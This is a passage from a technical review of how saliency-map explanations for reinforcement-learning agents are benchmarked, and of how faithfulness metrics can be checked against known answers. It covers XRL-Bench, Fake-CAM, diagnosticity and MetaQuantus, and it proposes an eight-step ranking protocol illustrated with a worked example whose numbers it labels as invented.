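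Even a secure lead would not support a conclusion about perturbation methods in general, because the image comparison includes only two. Both combine the outputs for all actions, whereas PGI and PGU track the output for a single action, and Xiong and colleagues give this as a reason for the two methods' weak results on tabular data. TabularLIME, also a perturbation method, has the best score in four of the eight PGI and PGU columns for the tabular games, more than the three gradient-based methods combined.

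### The benchmark's own method

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues invented, has the best score in seven of the eight AIM and AUM columns. Most of these leads are large. On Cart Pole, for example, its AIM is 0.134, against 0.260 for the next best method, but its lead on Dunk City Dynasty is only 0.214 against 0.215. It has the best score in only one of the eight PGI and PGU columns.

Xiong and colleagues, who devised AIM and AUM, attribute TabularSHAP's middling results on PGI and PGU to the imprecision of perturbations. A simpler explanation is that TabularSHAP's trees learn which action the agent takes, which is what AIM and AUM record, but are never given the Q-values, which PGI and PGU record for the DQN agents. The differences for two games, calculated as before, fit this explanation.

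| Method | Cart Pole, AUM − AIM | Cart Pole, PGI − PGU | Flappy Bird, AUM − AIM | Flappy Bird, PGI − PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.826 | −0.070 | 0.235 | 1.334 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.363 | 0.327 | −0.070 | 1.211 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.559 | 0.343 | −0.114 | 1.161 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.577 | 0.343 | −0.098 | 1.366 |
| SARFA | −0.044 | −0.066 | −0.020 | −0.073 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.018 | −0.158 | −0.019 | −0.071 |
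| TabularLIME | −0.049 | 0.317 | −0.048 | 0.979 |

On Cart Pole, TabularSHAP is far ahead when the metric records actions, but slightly worse than a random order when it records outputs under noise. On Flappy Bird, the six methods other than TabularSHAP all score below a random order on AUM − AIM, because erasing the features they ranked highest changed the action less often than erasing those they ranked lowest. (The paper wrongly puts AUM above AIM for these methods.) Yet four of the six are far better than random under noise, so their maps contain information about the network.

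Setting features to 0 may be part of the problem. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation. An angle of 0 means that the pole is upright, so setting the angle to 0 to remove it makes the pole appear upright to the agent even when it is tilting. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* gives another reason to expect metrics to conflict. It found that faithfulness metrics disagree most when a method builds its maps in much the same way as one of the metrics tests them.

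### SARFA and Noise Sensitivity in both benchmarks

XRL-Bench and the Atari benchmark share one game, Breakout, and two methods, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity. When Huber and colleagues tracked the Q-value, Noise Sensitivity ranked above SARFA under both replacements, and XRL-Bench's PGI and PGU give the same order. When Huber and colleagues tracked the advantage with black replacement, SARFA ranked higher. The closest equivalents in XRL-Bench are the metrics that record actions, but their results are inconclusive, since SARFA leads by 0.005 on AIM and trails by 0.117 on AUM.

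So the only ranking that both benchmarks support is Noise Sensitivity above SARFA for explaining Breakout Q-values. The benchmarks used different agents, inputs and metrics, so their agreement is more informative than a rerun of one benchmark would be. But it covers only one pair of methods on one game, and it doesn't show whether either method's maps are good.

### Later versions and uses

The software page for Fuxi AI Lab's *XRL-Bench* has leaderboards for Dunk City Dynasty, Lunar Lander and Breakout. They repeat the paper's figures without error estimates or newer methods, and they omit Pong, where PGI and PGU conflict most. But the code, trained agents and recorded states are public, so anyone could rerun the comparison with a random map, repeated samples and a single rule for ranking features. This is a strength in a field where, according to Saulières, only 55 of 238 papers compare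 their explanations with those of another method for reinforcement learning.

The leaderboards also list a fifth metric, relative input stability, which measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. DeepSHAP does well on it, with 0.044 on Pong against 5.490 for GradientSHAP. But this metric doesn't measure faithfulness, since a map that never changed would get a perfect score.

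Later papers have mostly cited XRL-Bench for its criteria, not its rankings. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024), for example, refers to the benchmark's focus on fidelity and stability. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of fidelity measures and proposes a different kind of test. In the planned test, a coding agent built on a large language model receives one explanation method and a deliberately broken reinforcement-learning agent to repair. The method's score is how well the repaired agent performs. The planned faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high.

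Xiong and colleagues report one repair of this kind themselves. In Naraka: Bladepoint, a NetEase fighting game, AI-controlled players kept attacking twice before using a special move when one attack should have been enough. TabularSHAP's scores for one such moment showed that the main reason was an input marking the move as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a bug in the game's interface, which failed to register that the player was still on the ground. The behaviour improved after they fixed it.

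The repair is good evidence that TabularSHAP can be useful, and it doesn't depend on any of the four metrics. But one repair can't support a ranking, because the paper doesn't report whether the other six methods, or an engineer reading the inputs directly, would have found the same bug. Rachum and colleagues plan to include a baseline in which the coding agent gets no explanation. They cite earlier work on auditing language models in which tools that scored well when tested alone often failed to help investigators.

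## Checking a metric against a known answer

A metric can rank saliency methods in the same order on every frame and still be wrong. For example, suppose we score each saliency map of an Atari frame by the average brightness of the pixels it ranks highest. Most objects in these games are bright and most backgrounds are black, so this score would probably give very stable rankings. But the score is computed without running the network, so it can't measure faithfulness.

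Measuring a metric's accuracy directly requires the true importance of every pixel, which nobody knows for a trained network. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call this the Challenge of Unverifiability in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Without a way to verify a map, nobody can verify the score a metric gives it. Researchers get around the problem by constructing cases where they know at least part of the answer.

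### Maps that have to be bad

The easiest test case to construct is a saliency map that ignores the network and so can't be faithful. If a metric rates such a map above real methods, either the metric is invalid or the methods are useless. Random maps beat every real method in two of the Atari comparisons, and an edge detector was among the best on CIFAR-10 when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

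Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a deliberately useless map called Fake-CAM in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. It imitates class activation mapping, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. But for every image, it scores the top-left corner 0 and every other position 1.

The test of Fake-CAM used two metrics from earlier work on saliency methods. Both multiply the image by the map, so that only the marked parts stay visible, and run the network on the result. Average drop is the mean percentage fall in the network's confidence, counting any rise as 0. Average increase is the percentage of images on which confidence rises. The table compares Fake-CAM with Score-CAM, the best real method on both metrics, over 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

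| Network | Average drop, Fake-CAM (low is better) | Average drop, Score-CAM | Average increase, Fake-CAM (high is better) | Average increase, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 26.13 | 45.51 | 24.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 12.81 | 45.37 | 40.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 8.61 | 47.54 | 46.00 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 7.20 | 43.98 | 47.93 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.34 | 7.20 | 46.70 | 45.70 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.26 | 5.37 | 42.43 | 47.70 |

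Fake-CAM has the best average drop for all six networks and the best average increase for four, although according to the paper's text it is best on both for all six. It hides almost none of the image, so confidence hardly falls. Confidence rises nearly as often as it falls, which explains why average increase is a little under 50%.

Deletion ranks Fake-CAM last on all six networks, and insertion ranks it last on five. But on VGG-16, its insertion score of 35.70 beats three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM at 19.56. All but one of the positions in Fake-CAM's map have the same value, so these tests remove or restore pixels in an essentially arbitrary order.

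Poppi and colleagues propose a combined score that also penalises large maps. The score is the harmonic mean of three quantities: 1 minus the average drop, 1 minus the map's complexity (its average saliency score), and its coherency, which measures how little the map changes when the method explains the masked image. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its combined score is almost 0.

Other useless maps could still score well. A fixed blob covering the middle 40% of every picture would have a coherency of 1 because it never changes. Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, so the network might lose only 20% of its confidence. The combined score would then be 3/(1/1 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.8) = 0.77, between Grad-CAM's 0.75 and Score-CAM's 0.78 on ResNet-50.

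The insertion test in the Atari benchmark and the four main metrics in XRL-Bench alter a fixed number of features at a time, so marking everything can't raise a map's score. The blob is more of a worry because objects in a game often stay in the same part of the screen, so a fixed map of where they usually are might score well without any information about the agent.

### Random maps on vision transformers

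In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) compared ten saliency methods with random maps, using three vision transformers, three sets of photographs and four removal metrics. The random maps scored about as well as the real methods, and better than some leading ones, such as Transformer Attribution. The paper shows this comparison in a chart, so the margins are hard to judge.

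One of its examples, a photograph of a bird, suggests a cause. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9 for two real methods and for the random map, so their curves had almost no room to differ after that point. This resembles the near-tie under black patches in the MRI study, although the replacement colour here was the image's mean.

The metrics also conflicted with each other. Integrated Gradients scored best on the three metrics that remove the most relevant pixels first and worst on the one that removes the least relevant first.

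Wu and colleagues propose a metric called SaCo, which divides the pixels into groups by saliency rank, usually ten, and removes each group separately from the intact image rather than cumulatively. For every pair of groups, it checks whether removing the one with higher saliency causes the larger drop in output. If so, it adds the difference in saliency to a total, and if not, it subtracts it. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a score from −1 to 1.

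Suppose three groups have saliencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and cause drops of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The top two groups are in the wrong order, which subtracts 0.3 from the total. The other two pairs are in the right order and add 0.5 and 0.2. The score is (−0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2)/1.0 = 0.4.

A random map scores 0 on average because each pair is equally likely to be in either order. SaCo therefore passes the random-map test by construction, so passing is weak evidence that it ranks real methods correctly. Its rankings also depend on the number of groups. On ImageNet, Transformer Attribution scores higher than ATTCAT with five groups (0.57 to 0.32) but lower with twenty (0.29 to 0.36). Because SaCo removes one group at a time, it can also miss features that can substitute for each other, like the two enemies that occlusion missed.

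LRP scores only 0.01 on SaCo with ten groups, hardly more than noise. LRP may be that poor on these networks, or SaCo may score it incorrectly. A test with random maps can't show which is true, on photographs or on game frames, because only the random map has a known answer.

### Diagnosticity

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, by Chan, Kong and Liang, turns the comparison with random maps into a number. A metric's diagnosticity is the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

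D(F) = P(F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To estimate it, they paired explanations from LIME, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Word Omission (occlusion for text) with random scores for the same text, and assumed the real explanation was more faithful. They collected 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers, the transformer BERT and a convolutional network. The table averages over the datasets.

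| Metric | What it measures | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in output after removing the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | Fall in output after keeping only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | Correlation of scores with output as words return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Correlation of scores with the effects of removing words | 66.9% | 71.0% |
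| Flip fraction | Share of words to remove before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Top-word flip | Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Top-word flip can have a diagnosticity of 8.1% without usually favouring random explanations, because it gives only 0 or 1, most pairs tie at 0, and a tie counts as a failure. Suppose removing the top word changes the decision for 10% of real explanations and 3% of random ones, independently. The real explanation then scores higher in 9.7% of pairs and the random one in 2.7%. Diagnosticity is 9.7%, although the metric is right in 78% of the pairs that don't tie. Such a metric is nearly useless for a single input but might still work when averaged over many.

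The estimate also assumes that the real explanation in each pair is the more faithful one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails with probability at most ε, the estimate is wrong by at most ε. They presume that ε is small but don't know its value. An ε of 0.1 would allow an error of ten percentage points, as large as the gap between comprehensiveness and correlation on BERT.

Random scores are also easy to beat. Two real methods are usually closer in quality, so a metric that distinguishes a real explanation from random scores 75% of the time may do much worse at distinguishing between two real explanations. In one of the paper's examples, a film review, flip fraction ranks LIME best of four methods, while sufficiency ranks it worst.

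A metric's diagnosticity also varies by task. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticity of only 0.394 for normalized comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalized sufficiency. Variants of the two metrics that account for the size of the importance scores reached 0.529 and 0.462. The scores varied more between tasks than between saliency methods, so a figure measured on film reviews is weak evidence of how well a metric works on game frames.

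### Pairs with a known difference in reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, replaced the random explanation with a plausible one that gives the wrong reason. They worked with language models that explain their answers in words. In one example, they altered the knowledge of two copies of a model so that one identified the singer Rihanna as a researcher and the other identified her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one copy is unfaithful to the other.

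One study tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen and Gemma. Only one metric scored above 0.5, the level of random guessing, in all eight combinations of task and model. It measures whether rewording the model's reasoning changes its answer. It never scored above 0.61, and only five of its eight scores were significantly above 0.5.

The Filler Tokens metric replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how much the prediction changes. On fact-checking, it scored 0.824 with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma, so it ranked the wrong explanation higher in most pairs with Gemma. Repeating the experiment on similar questions would probably give the same result, and that consistency would raise the metric's score on a reliability test.

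The known answer is reliable only if the alteration worked. Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each altered model found the supposedly faithful explanation more probable than the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for the analogy task, so the analogy results mean little.

These numbers don't apply to saliency maps, but the experiment could be adapted to them. Researchers could train two agents that make the same move for different known reasons, then test whether, for each agent, a metric gives that agent's own map a better score than the other agent's map. This would be a harder test than comparing against random maps, because both maps would highlight real objects. It would still cover only differences that researchers know how to build in.

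### Controlled disturbance

Hedström and colleagues do without a better and a worse map. Their software, MetaQuantus, disturbs either the input or the network's weights and observes how a metric responds. A disturbance is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. For images, they suggest noise between −0.001 and 0.001 as a minor disturbance and noise between 0 and 1 as a disruptive one. The software recomputes the saliency maps each time and calculates four numbers between 0 and 1:

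- After a minor disturbance, the average p-value of a test for a change in the metric's scores. A high value is good.
- After a minor disturbance, the share of saliency methods that keep their rank.
- After a disruptive disturbance, 1 minus the average p-value, so that a clear change in the scores is good.
- After a disruptive disturbance, the share of scores that get worse.

The final score is the average of the four. On ImageNet, it was 0.70 for Pixel-Flipping, a form of deletion, and 0.48 for Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random groups of pixels and correlates the effects with the map's scores.

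The ranking results are more informative than these averages. The ImageNet test compared three saliency methods, so random reshuffling would leave each one in place a third of the time. With Faithfulness Correlation, methods kept their rank 34% of the time in one version of the test and 33% in the other. Its rankings were therefore no more stable than chance under a negligible disturbance, although the random choice of groups may explain part of this instability. With Pixel-Flipping, methods kept their rank 71% and 72% of the time in the two versions.

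The p-values are harder to interpret. If a minor disturbance moves scores up and down at random, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A well-behaved metric therefore scores about 0.5 on this criterion. Most of the published values are close to that, so most metrics cannot reach a final score of 1.

The disruptive half of the test has a more serious problem, because it could penalize a valid faithfulness metric. Scrambling a network's weights and recomputing the gradient map produces the exact gradient of the scrambled network. The new map describes that network as accurately as the old map described the trained one, yet MetaQuantus gives a metric a higher score for rating the new map lower.

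Hedström and colleagues state that their test measures reliability and that validity remains an open question. The test could still help with agents, because a ranking isn't usable if noise too weak to change any of the agent's moves reorders the saliency methods. But the metric may be consistently wrong even if the order holds.

### A hint planted in the frame

With agents, researchers can also plant the answer that a saliency map should find. Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency could reveal an agent that earns high rewards for the "wrong reasons" by planting a hint in the frame and checking whether the map highlighted it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* describes this as the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps, since they had inserted the right answer themselves.

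The same experiment can test a metric. If an agent relies on the hint, a map that marks it should score better than one that doesn't. Suppose a small square in the corner is white when the agent should fire and black when it should wait, and switching the square to the wrong colour lowers the chosen action's Q-value from 5 to 1. A deletion test that replaces pixels with black switches the square only on the white frames. On the black frames it leaves the square unchanged, so a map that correctly marks the hint gets no credit for it. Without a planted hint, nobody could tell whether the metric or the map had failed.

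The researcher has to change the hint and see whether play suffers, to confirm that the agent uses it. Even then, the experiment establishes the right answer for only one feature, not how the ghosts and pellets should rank below it. A small square in a fixed place is also easier to find than most things an agent relies on. The agent has to learn with the hint present, so this test can't be run on an agent already in use.

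### Changing the game instead of the pixels

*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, tests what people conclude from saliency maps. It collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from earlier papers, only three of which came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues first state a claim that an experiment could refute: if certain objects are salient, the agent has learned to recognise something that leads to a certain behaviour. They then change the state of the game and look at the saliency map again. They used Toybox, a version of Atari games in which researchers can move objects or edit the score, so the altered frames show ordinary game scenes, unlike frames with blackened pixels. The agents were actor-critics trained on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The experiments covered three kinds of map: gradient maps, Greydanus and colleagues'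 blur method, and object saliency, which masks whole objects.

In Breakout, the maps highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim the ball through such gaps. If so, the gap should stay salient wherever it is. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, the gap became less salient when the wall moved one way and more salient when it moved the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern.

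In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers altered the score display in four ways, ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps for each, and measured how reward and saliency changed from normal play. The table shows the correlation between these two changes.

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blur method | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | not reported |
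| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

The agent earned less under the altered displays, usually because it died earlier, but saliency on the score hardly changed. The paper's text describes only one of the four object-saliency correlations as significant, but its table lists three as significant, with p-values below 0.001. Those p-values appear to have been calculated as if successive time steps were independent, which would make them far too small. Early deaths also distort the correlations, because the researchers set saliency to zero after a death and kept the reward at its last value.

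The last experiment tested whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player. With object saliency, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies in recorded play, and from −0.06 to 0.04 when the researchers moved the enemies. The paper reports finding no correlation for the blur method either, but its table gives −0.19 to −0.32 in recorded play, so nearer enemies did tend to be more salient. That pattern mostly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that something other than distance caused it. For some enemies, though, the p-values imply samples of little more than 100 frames, too few to rule out a weak effect.

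Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. This is a convincing criticism of how people use the maps, but it doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful. A network may depend on a gap on the right more than on the same gap on the left, in which case a faithful map would change when the wall moves. In Amidar, the maps marked the score as important, and altering the score did hurt the agent's performance, but the maps couldn't show how the agent used the score.

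The Amidar agent played worse when its score display was wrong, so an agent can depend on the score even when the rules don't require it. This also weakens a piece of evidence for SARFA, namely that it never marked the score display in the Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues looked at.

Researchers could also test a metric by changing the game, though Atrey and colleagues did not try this. If moving an enemy changes the agent's move and recolouring a wall doesn't, a metric should favour the map that ranks the enemy above the wall. The test gives an answer for whole objects but not for individual pixels. It can also mislead when a change affects more than the experimenter intended. For instance, moving an enemy next to the player changes the danger and the escape routes as well as the distance.

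### Human gaze

Other researchers have compared agents' saliency maps with recordings of where people look while playing. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* cites one such study, by Nikulin and colleagues in 2019, but objects that human gaze is a proxy for the agent's computation. A person looks at one spot at a time and remembers the rest, while a DQN receives the whole frame at once.

An agent and a human player may rely on different things. Greydanus and colleagues described a Pong agent whose saliency maps highlighted little besides its own paddle, not even the ball, and suggested that it had learned a fixed series of moves that beat a predictable opponent. If that account is right, comparing its maps with the gaze of human players, who watch the ball, would penalise a faithful map and reward an unfaithful one. Agreement with human gaze therefore measures plausibility, and it is not evidence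 that a metric favouring human-looking maps measures faithfulness.

### A game console with known wiring

The most complete known answer so far is for the machine that runs the games, the Atari 2600. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, June 2026) describes two new software versions of it. On all 64 games tested, both exactly match a standard emulator's 128 bytes of memory and every pixel of its screen. Researchers can therefore inspect every register, byte and pixel, along with the program that connects them. An earlier study tested the methods of neuroscience on a similar chip. The methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but failed to recover how the chip was organised.

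Unlike an ordinary emulator, the new versions also supply gradients. They run the exact program forwards but replace its abrupt decisions with smooth ones when calculating gradients backwards. Maier and colleagues tried this on Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. A naive gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, as if the joystick had no effect.

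The gradient is zero because the program stores the cannon's position as a whole number of columns. A tiny nudge of the joystick doesn't reach the next column, so the screen stays the same, but a full push moves the cannon. The zero is therefore correct for tiny nudges but misleading about what the joystick does, much like the gradient of 0 for the enemy in the saturated function. When the researchers made the position vary smoothly, the gradient for a rightward push fell entirely on the cannon. Working backwards from the cannon's movement gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

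This success is a limited test of saliency, because Maier and colleagues knew where the naive gradient failed and put the smooth step there. Someone explaining an unfamiliar network wouldn't know where to put it. Maier and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They state that they don't rank saliency methods or study a learned agent, and that their gradients explain the known machine rather than an agent's policy.

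Researchers could use the console to check whether a metric gives higher scores to maps that match the known links between memory and screen. A metric that failed this test would be hard to trust on a neural network, but passing wouldn't guarantee that it works there, since a trained network, unlike a hand-written program, may spread information over many units. Researchers would also still have to choose which question the map should answer, because even in a simple linear function, which feature is more important can depend on how the inputs change.

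## Producing a ranking of saliency methods for an agent that others can rely on

Saulières surveyed reinforcement-learning papers published up to 2024 and found that only 23% compared their explanations with another method's. More comparisons would help, provided they avoid the problems of the existing ones, which the eight steps below guard against.

### Step 1: state the question

A saliency map can explain an agent's choice of action, its estimate of future reward, or its later performance. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these behaviour, prediction and outcome.

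*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that the answers can differ completely. In one example, an agent crossing a city reaches a junction where left and right are equally good, and turns left only if it sees a road sign. The sign determines the action but does not affect the length of the journey. In another, an agent on a small grid should always move north. In one square, knowing its vertical position lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, so that feature gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would move north and earn 8 from that square whatever it knew.

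For a DQN, the three questions correspond to the advantage, the Q-value and the game score. If two people on the project disagree about whether a good map should mark the fruit in the maze game, the question is still too vague.

### Step 2: fix the settings, then tune on separate episodes

A ranking is more reliable if the evaluators write down the replacement values, step size, number of frames and averaging rule before anyone sees it. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that choosing among settings from published papers can change which method ranks first.

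A change in the scoring rule can also change a ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which examines how researchers compare learning algorithms, gives an example. An algorithm called CURL seemed to beat one called DER, but CURL's evaluation used a protocol based on maximum scores. Under that protocol, DER scored far above CURL's published results.

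Researchers should tune the saliency methods on episodes that the final test doesn't use. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials and the same time limit per map. Tuning should cover all the replacement values, because tuning on black alone selects maps that suit black. If a method's score drops sharply from the tuning episodes to the test episodes, it has been overfitted to the tuning episodes.

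### Step 3: include a random map and an edge detector

A random map shows how much of a score would come from removing pixels in any order, and an edge detector shows how much comes from merely finding the visible objects. If the real maps are smooth, it helps to add a random map made of blobs, because scattered holes can disturb a network more than connected ones do.

A method that can't beat these baselines hasn't been shown to reveal anything about the agent. If most methods fail, the metric may be at fault, and the next step is to test it on a case with a known answer.

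### Step 4: sample many episodes and several agents

Frames from the same episode are very similar, so 200 frames from each of 20 episodes make a better sample than 4,000 from one. The episodes need different random starts, since an agent that always takes the action with the largest Q-value can play a deterministic game identically every time.

Training the same agent again also gives a different network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the causes, including the initial weights, the agent's exploration, the order in which it trains on past experience and small inconsistencies in graphics cards. It calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show whether the result would hold with a different one.

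"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" found that studies in the field usually use 3 to 10 training runs. In its tests on 26 Atari games, confidence intervals based on 3 runs were too narrow, while those based on 10 were about right. If leaving out one agent changes the ranking of saliency methods, the ranking needs to be based on more agents.

### Step 5: compare methods in pairs on the same states

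Subtracting one method's score from another's on the same frame removes the variation that the two share. If both scores have standard deviation σ and correlate at ρ, their difference has standard deviation

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If each method's scores have a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 and the two methods' scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference between paired scores is 0.09, compared with 0.28 for uncorrelated scores. Pairing then gives the same precision as ten times as much unpaired data.

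Researchers can produce a reliable ranking only if they keep every method's score on every state. They should publish those scores so that others can check the comparison. They should also check that every method has scores for the same number of states, since the numbers can differ if someone drops the frames on which a method failed.

### Step 6: resample whole episodes

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if the experiment were repeated. Each bootstrap sample consists of 20 episodes drawn at random from the 20 available, allowing repeats, with all the frames of each episode kept. The average scores and ranks are recomputed for each of 10,000 samples, and the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each rank and each difference. With several agents, each sample is drawn by choosing agents first and then episodes from each chosen agent.

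Agarwal and colleagues used 200,000 resamples to estimate how often each of several algorithms would take each rank on six simulated control tasks. Most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were said to improve on.

With only a handful of agents, the bootstrap has few values to resample. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data to give tight intervals. A Student's t interval on the agents' averages is an alternative if the data fit its assumptions.

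The intervals should also allow for the number of comparisons. Four maps give six pairwise comparisons, so the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, replaces each 95% interval with a 99.2% one. If the intervals keep shrinking towards zero width as more frames are taken from the same episodes, the code is probably resampling frames instead of episodes.

### Step 7: repeat with other settings and metrics

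The whole comparison should be run with at least two replacement values and more than one metric that suits the question. Both should be chosen in advance, to avoid the temptation to stop adding settings once the preferred method is ahead. The averaging rule also needs checking, since Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of algorithms on Atari changed with the choice of average.

If the winner is always the method whose own perturbation matches the metric's, the comparison is measuring that match.

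When two methods' maps keep disagreeing, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both explain the same output in the same units, then that they use the same baseline and the same way of removing features. The next step is to check how much each map changes with a larger computing budget. The disagreement should count as real only after these checks.

### Step 8: report only the orderings that survive

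One method ranks above another only if the interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero, in the same direction, under every setting fixed in advance. All other pairs are ties. A tie doesn't mean that two methods are equally good, so the ranking should include the interval, which shows how large a difference is still possible. A well-established difference can also be too small to matter. Any table that ranks every method without a tie is suspect.

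### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers use three saliency methods, A, B and C, and an edge detector to explain why five agents trained on the same game chose their actions. Each agent plays four episodes, and the researchers score 200 frames from each of the 20 episodes. The metric is the symmetric relevance gain, which averages 0 for a random order.

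| Map | Black replacement | Rank | Blurred replacement | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.31 | 1 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Method B | 0.28 | 2 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Method C | 0.22 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Edge detector | 0.17 | 4 | 0.12 | 4 |

A would rank first in a paper that used only black. If the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.3 across frames, A's lead is 6.3 standard errors when the 4,000 frames are treated as independent. Across the 20 episodes, the standard deviation is 0.09, so the standard error is 0.09/√20 = 0.02 and the lead is only 1.5 standard errors. A comes first in about 93% of the resamples. Under black, the 95% intervals for the ranks are 1 to 2 for both A and B, and 3 to 4 for both C and the edge detector.

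The next table gives all six differences, with 95% intervals from resampling the 20 episodes as one pool.

| Difference | Black | Blurred | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.03 [−0.01, 0.07] | −0.06 [−0.10, −0.02] | No |
| A − C | 0.09 [0.03, 0.15] | 0.01 [−0.06, 0.08] | No |
| A − edge detector | 0.14 [0.10, 0.18] | 0.04 [−0.01, 0.09] | No |
| B − C | 0.06 [0.01, 0.11] | 0.07 [0.01, 0.13] | Yes |
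| B − edge detector | 0.11 [0.09, 0.13] | 0.10 [0.08, 0.12] | Yes |
| C − edge detector | 0.05 [−0.01, 0.11] | 0.03 [−0.04, 0.10] | No |

Two of the six orderings are left, and neither involves A. Correcting for the six comparisons would already put B's lead over C in doubt, and the results for each agent show why. The last column below is a 95% t interval based on the five agents' averages.

| Lead | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Interval |
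|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C, black | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | [−0.09, 0.21] |
| B over C, blurred | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 | [−0.10, 0.24] |
| B over edge detector, black | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 | [0.09, 0.13] |
| B over edge detector, blurred | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | [0.08, 0.12] |

Nearly all of B's lead over C comes from Agent 1. On the other four agents, the lead averages 0.01 or less. Pooling the episodes hid this because it treated Agent 1's four episodes as four separate pieces of evidence about agents in general.

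B's lead over the edge detector holds for every agent. Correcting for six comparisons widens the intervals for this lead to [0.08, 0.14] with black replacement and [0.07, 0.13] with blurring, but both still exclude zero. These results support only the claim that B explains these agents' choice of action better than an edge detector does, on this metric with either replacement. They don't establish whether to use A or B.

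### Disturbing features during play

To answer a question about the whole episode, researchers need to let the agent keep playing after they disturb the features. The usual measure, which Cheng and colleagues call the fidelity score, is how far the agent's performance falls when a fixed number of the marked features are disturbed. This test can distinguish the road sign at the junction, which changes the action but not the result, from a sign that keeps the agent off a dead-end road.

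In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) ran such a test on a robot arm in 30 simulated tasks. The robot's controller receives two camera views, the arm's position and a written instruction. They divided each task into three to six phases and ranked every combination of input and phase. They then replaced the top one to five combinations with average or empty inputs, reran the task from the same start, and recorded whether the robot still succeeded. In the insertion version, they kept only the top combinations. The table shows the areas under the resulting curves, with 95% intervals from resampling whole tasks 10,000 times. Higher is better for both versions.

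| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 [0.746, 0.861] | 0.104 [0.050, 0.163] |
| Remove one input at a time, rerun the task | 0.780 [0.697, 0.851] | 0.017 [0.002, 0.035] |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 [0.548, 0.777] | 0.030 [0.002, 0.062] |
| Random order | 0.278 [0.228, 0.325] | 0.005 [0.001, 0.009] |

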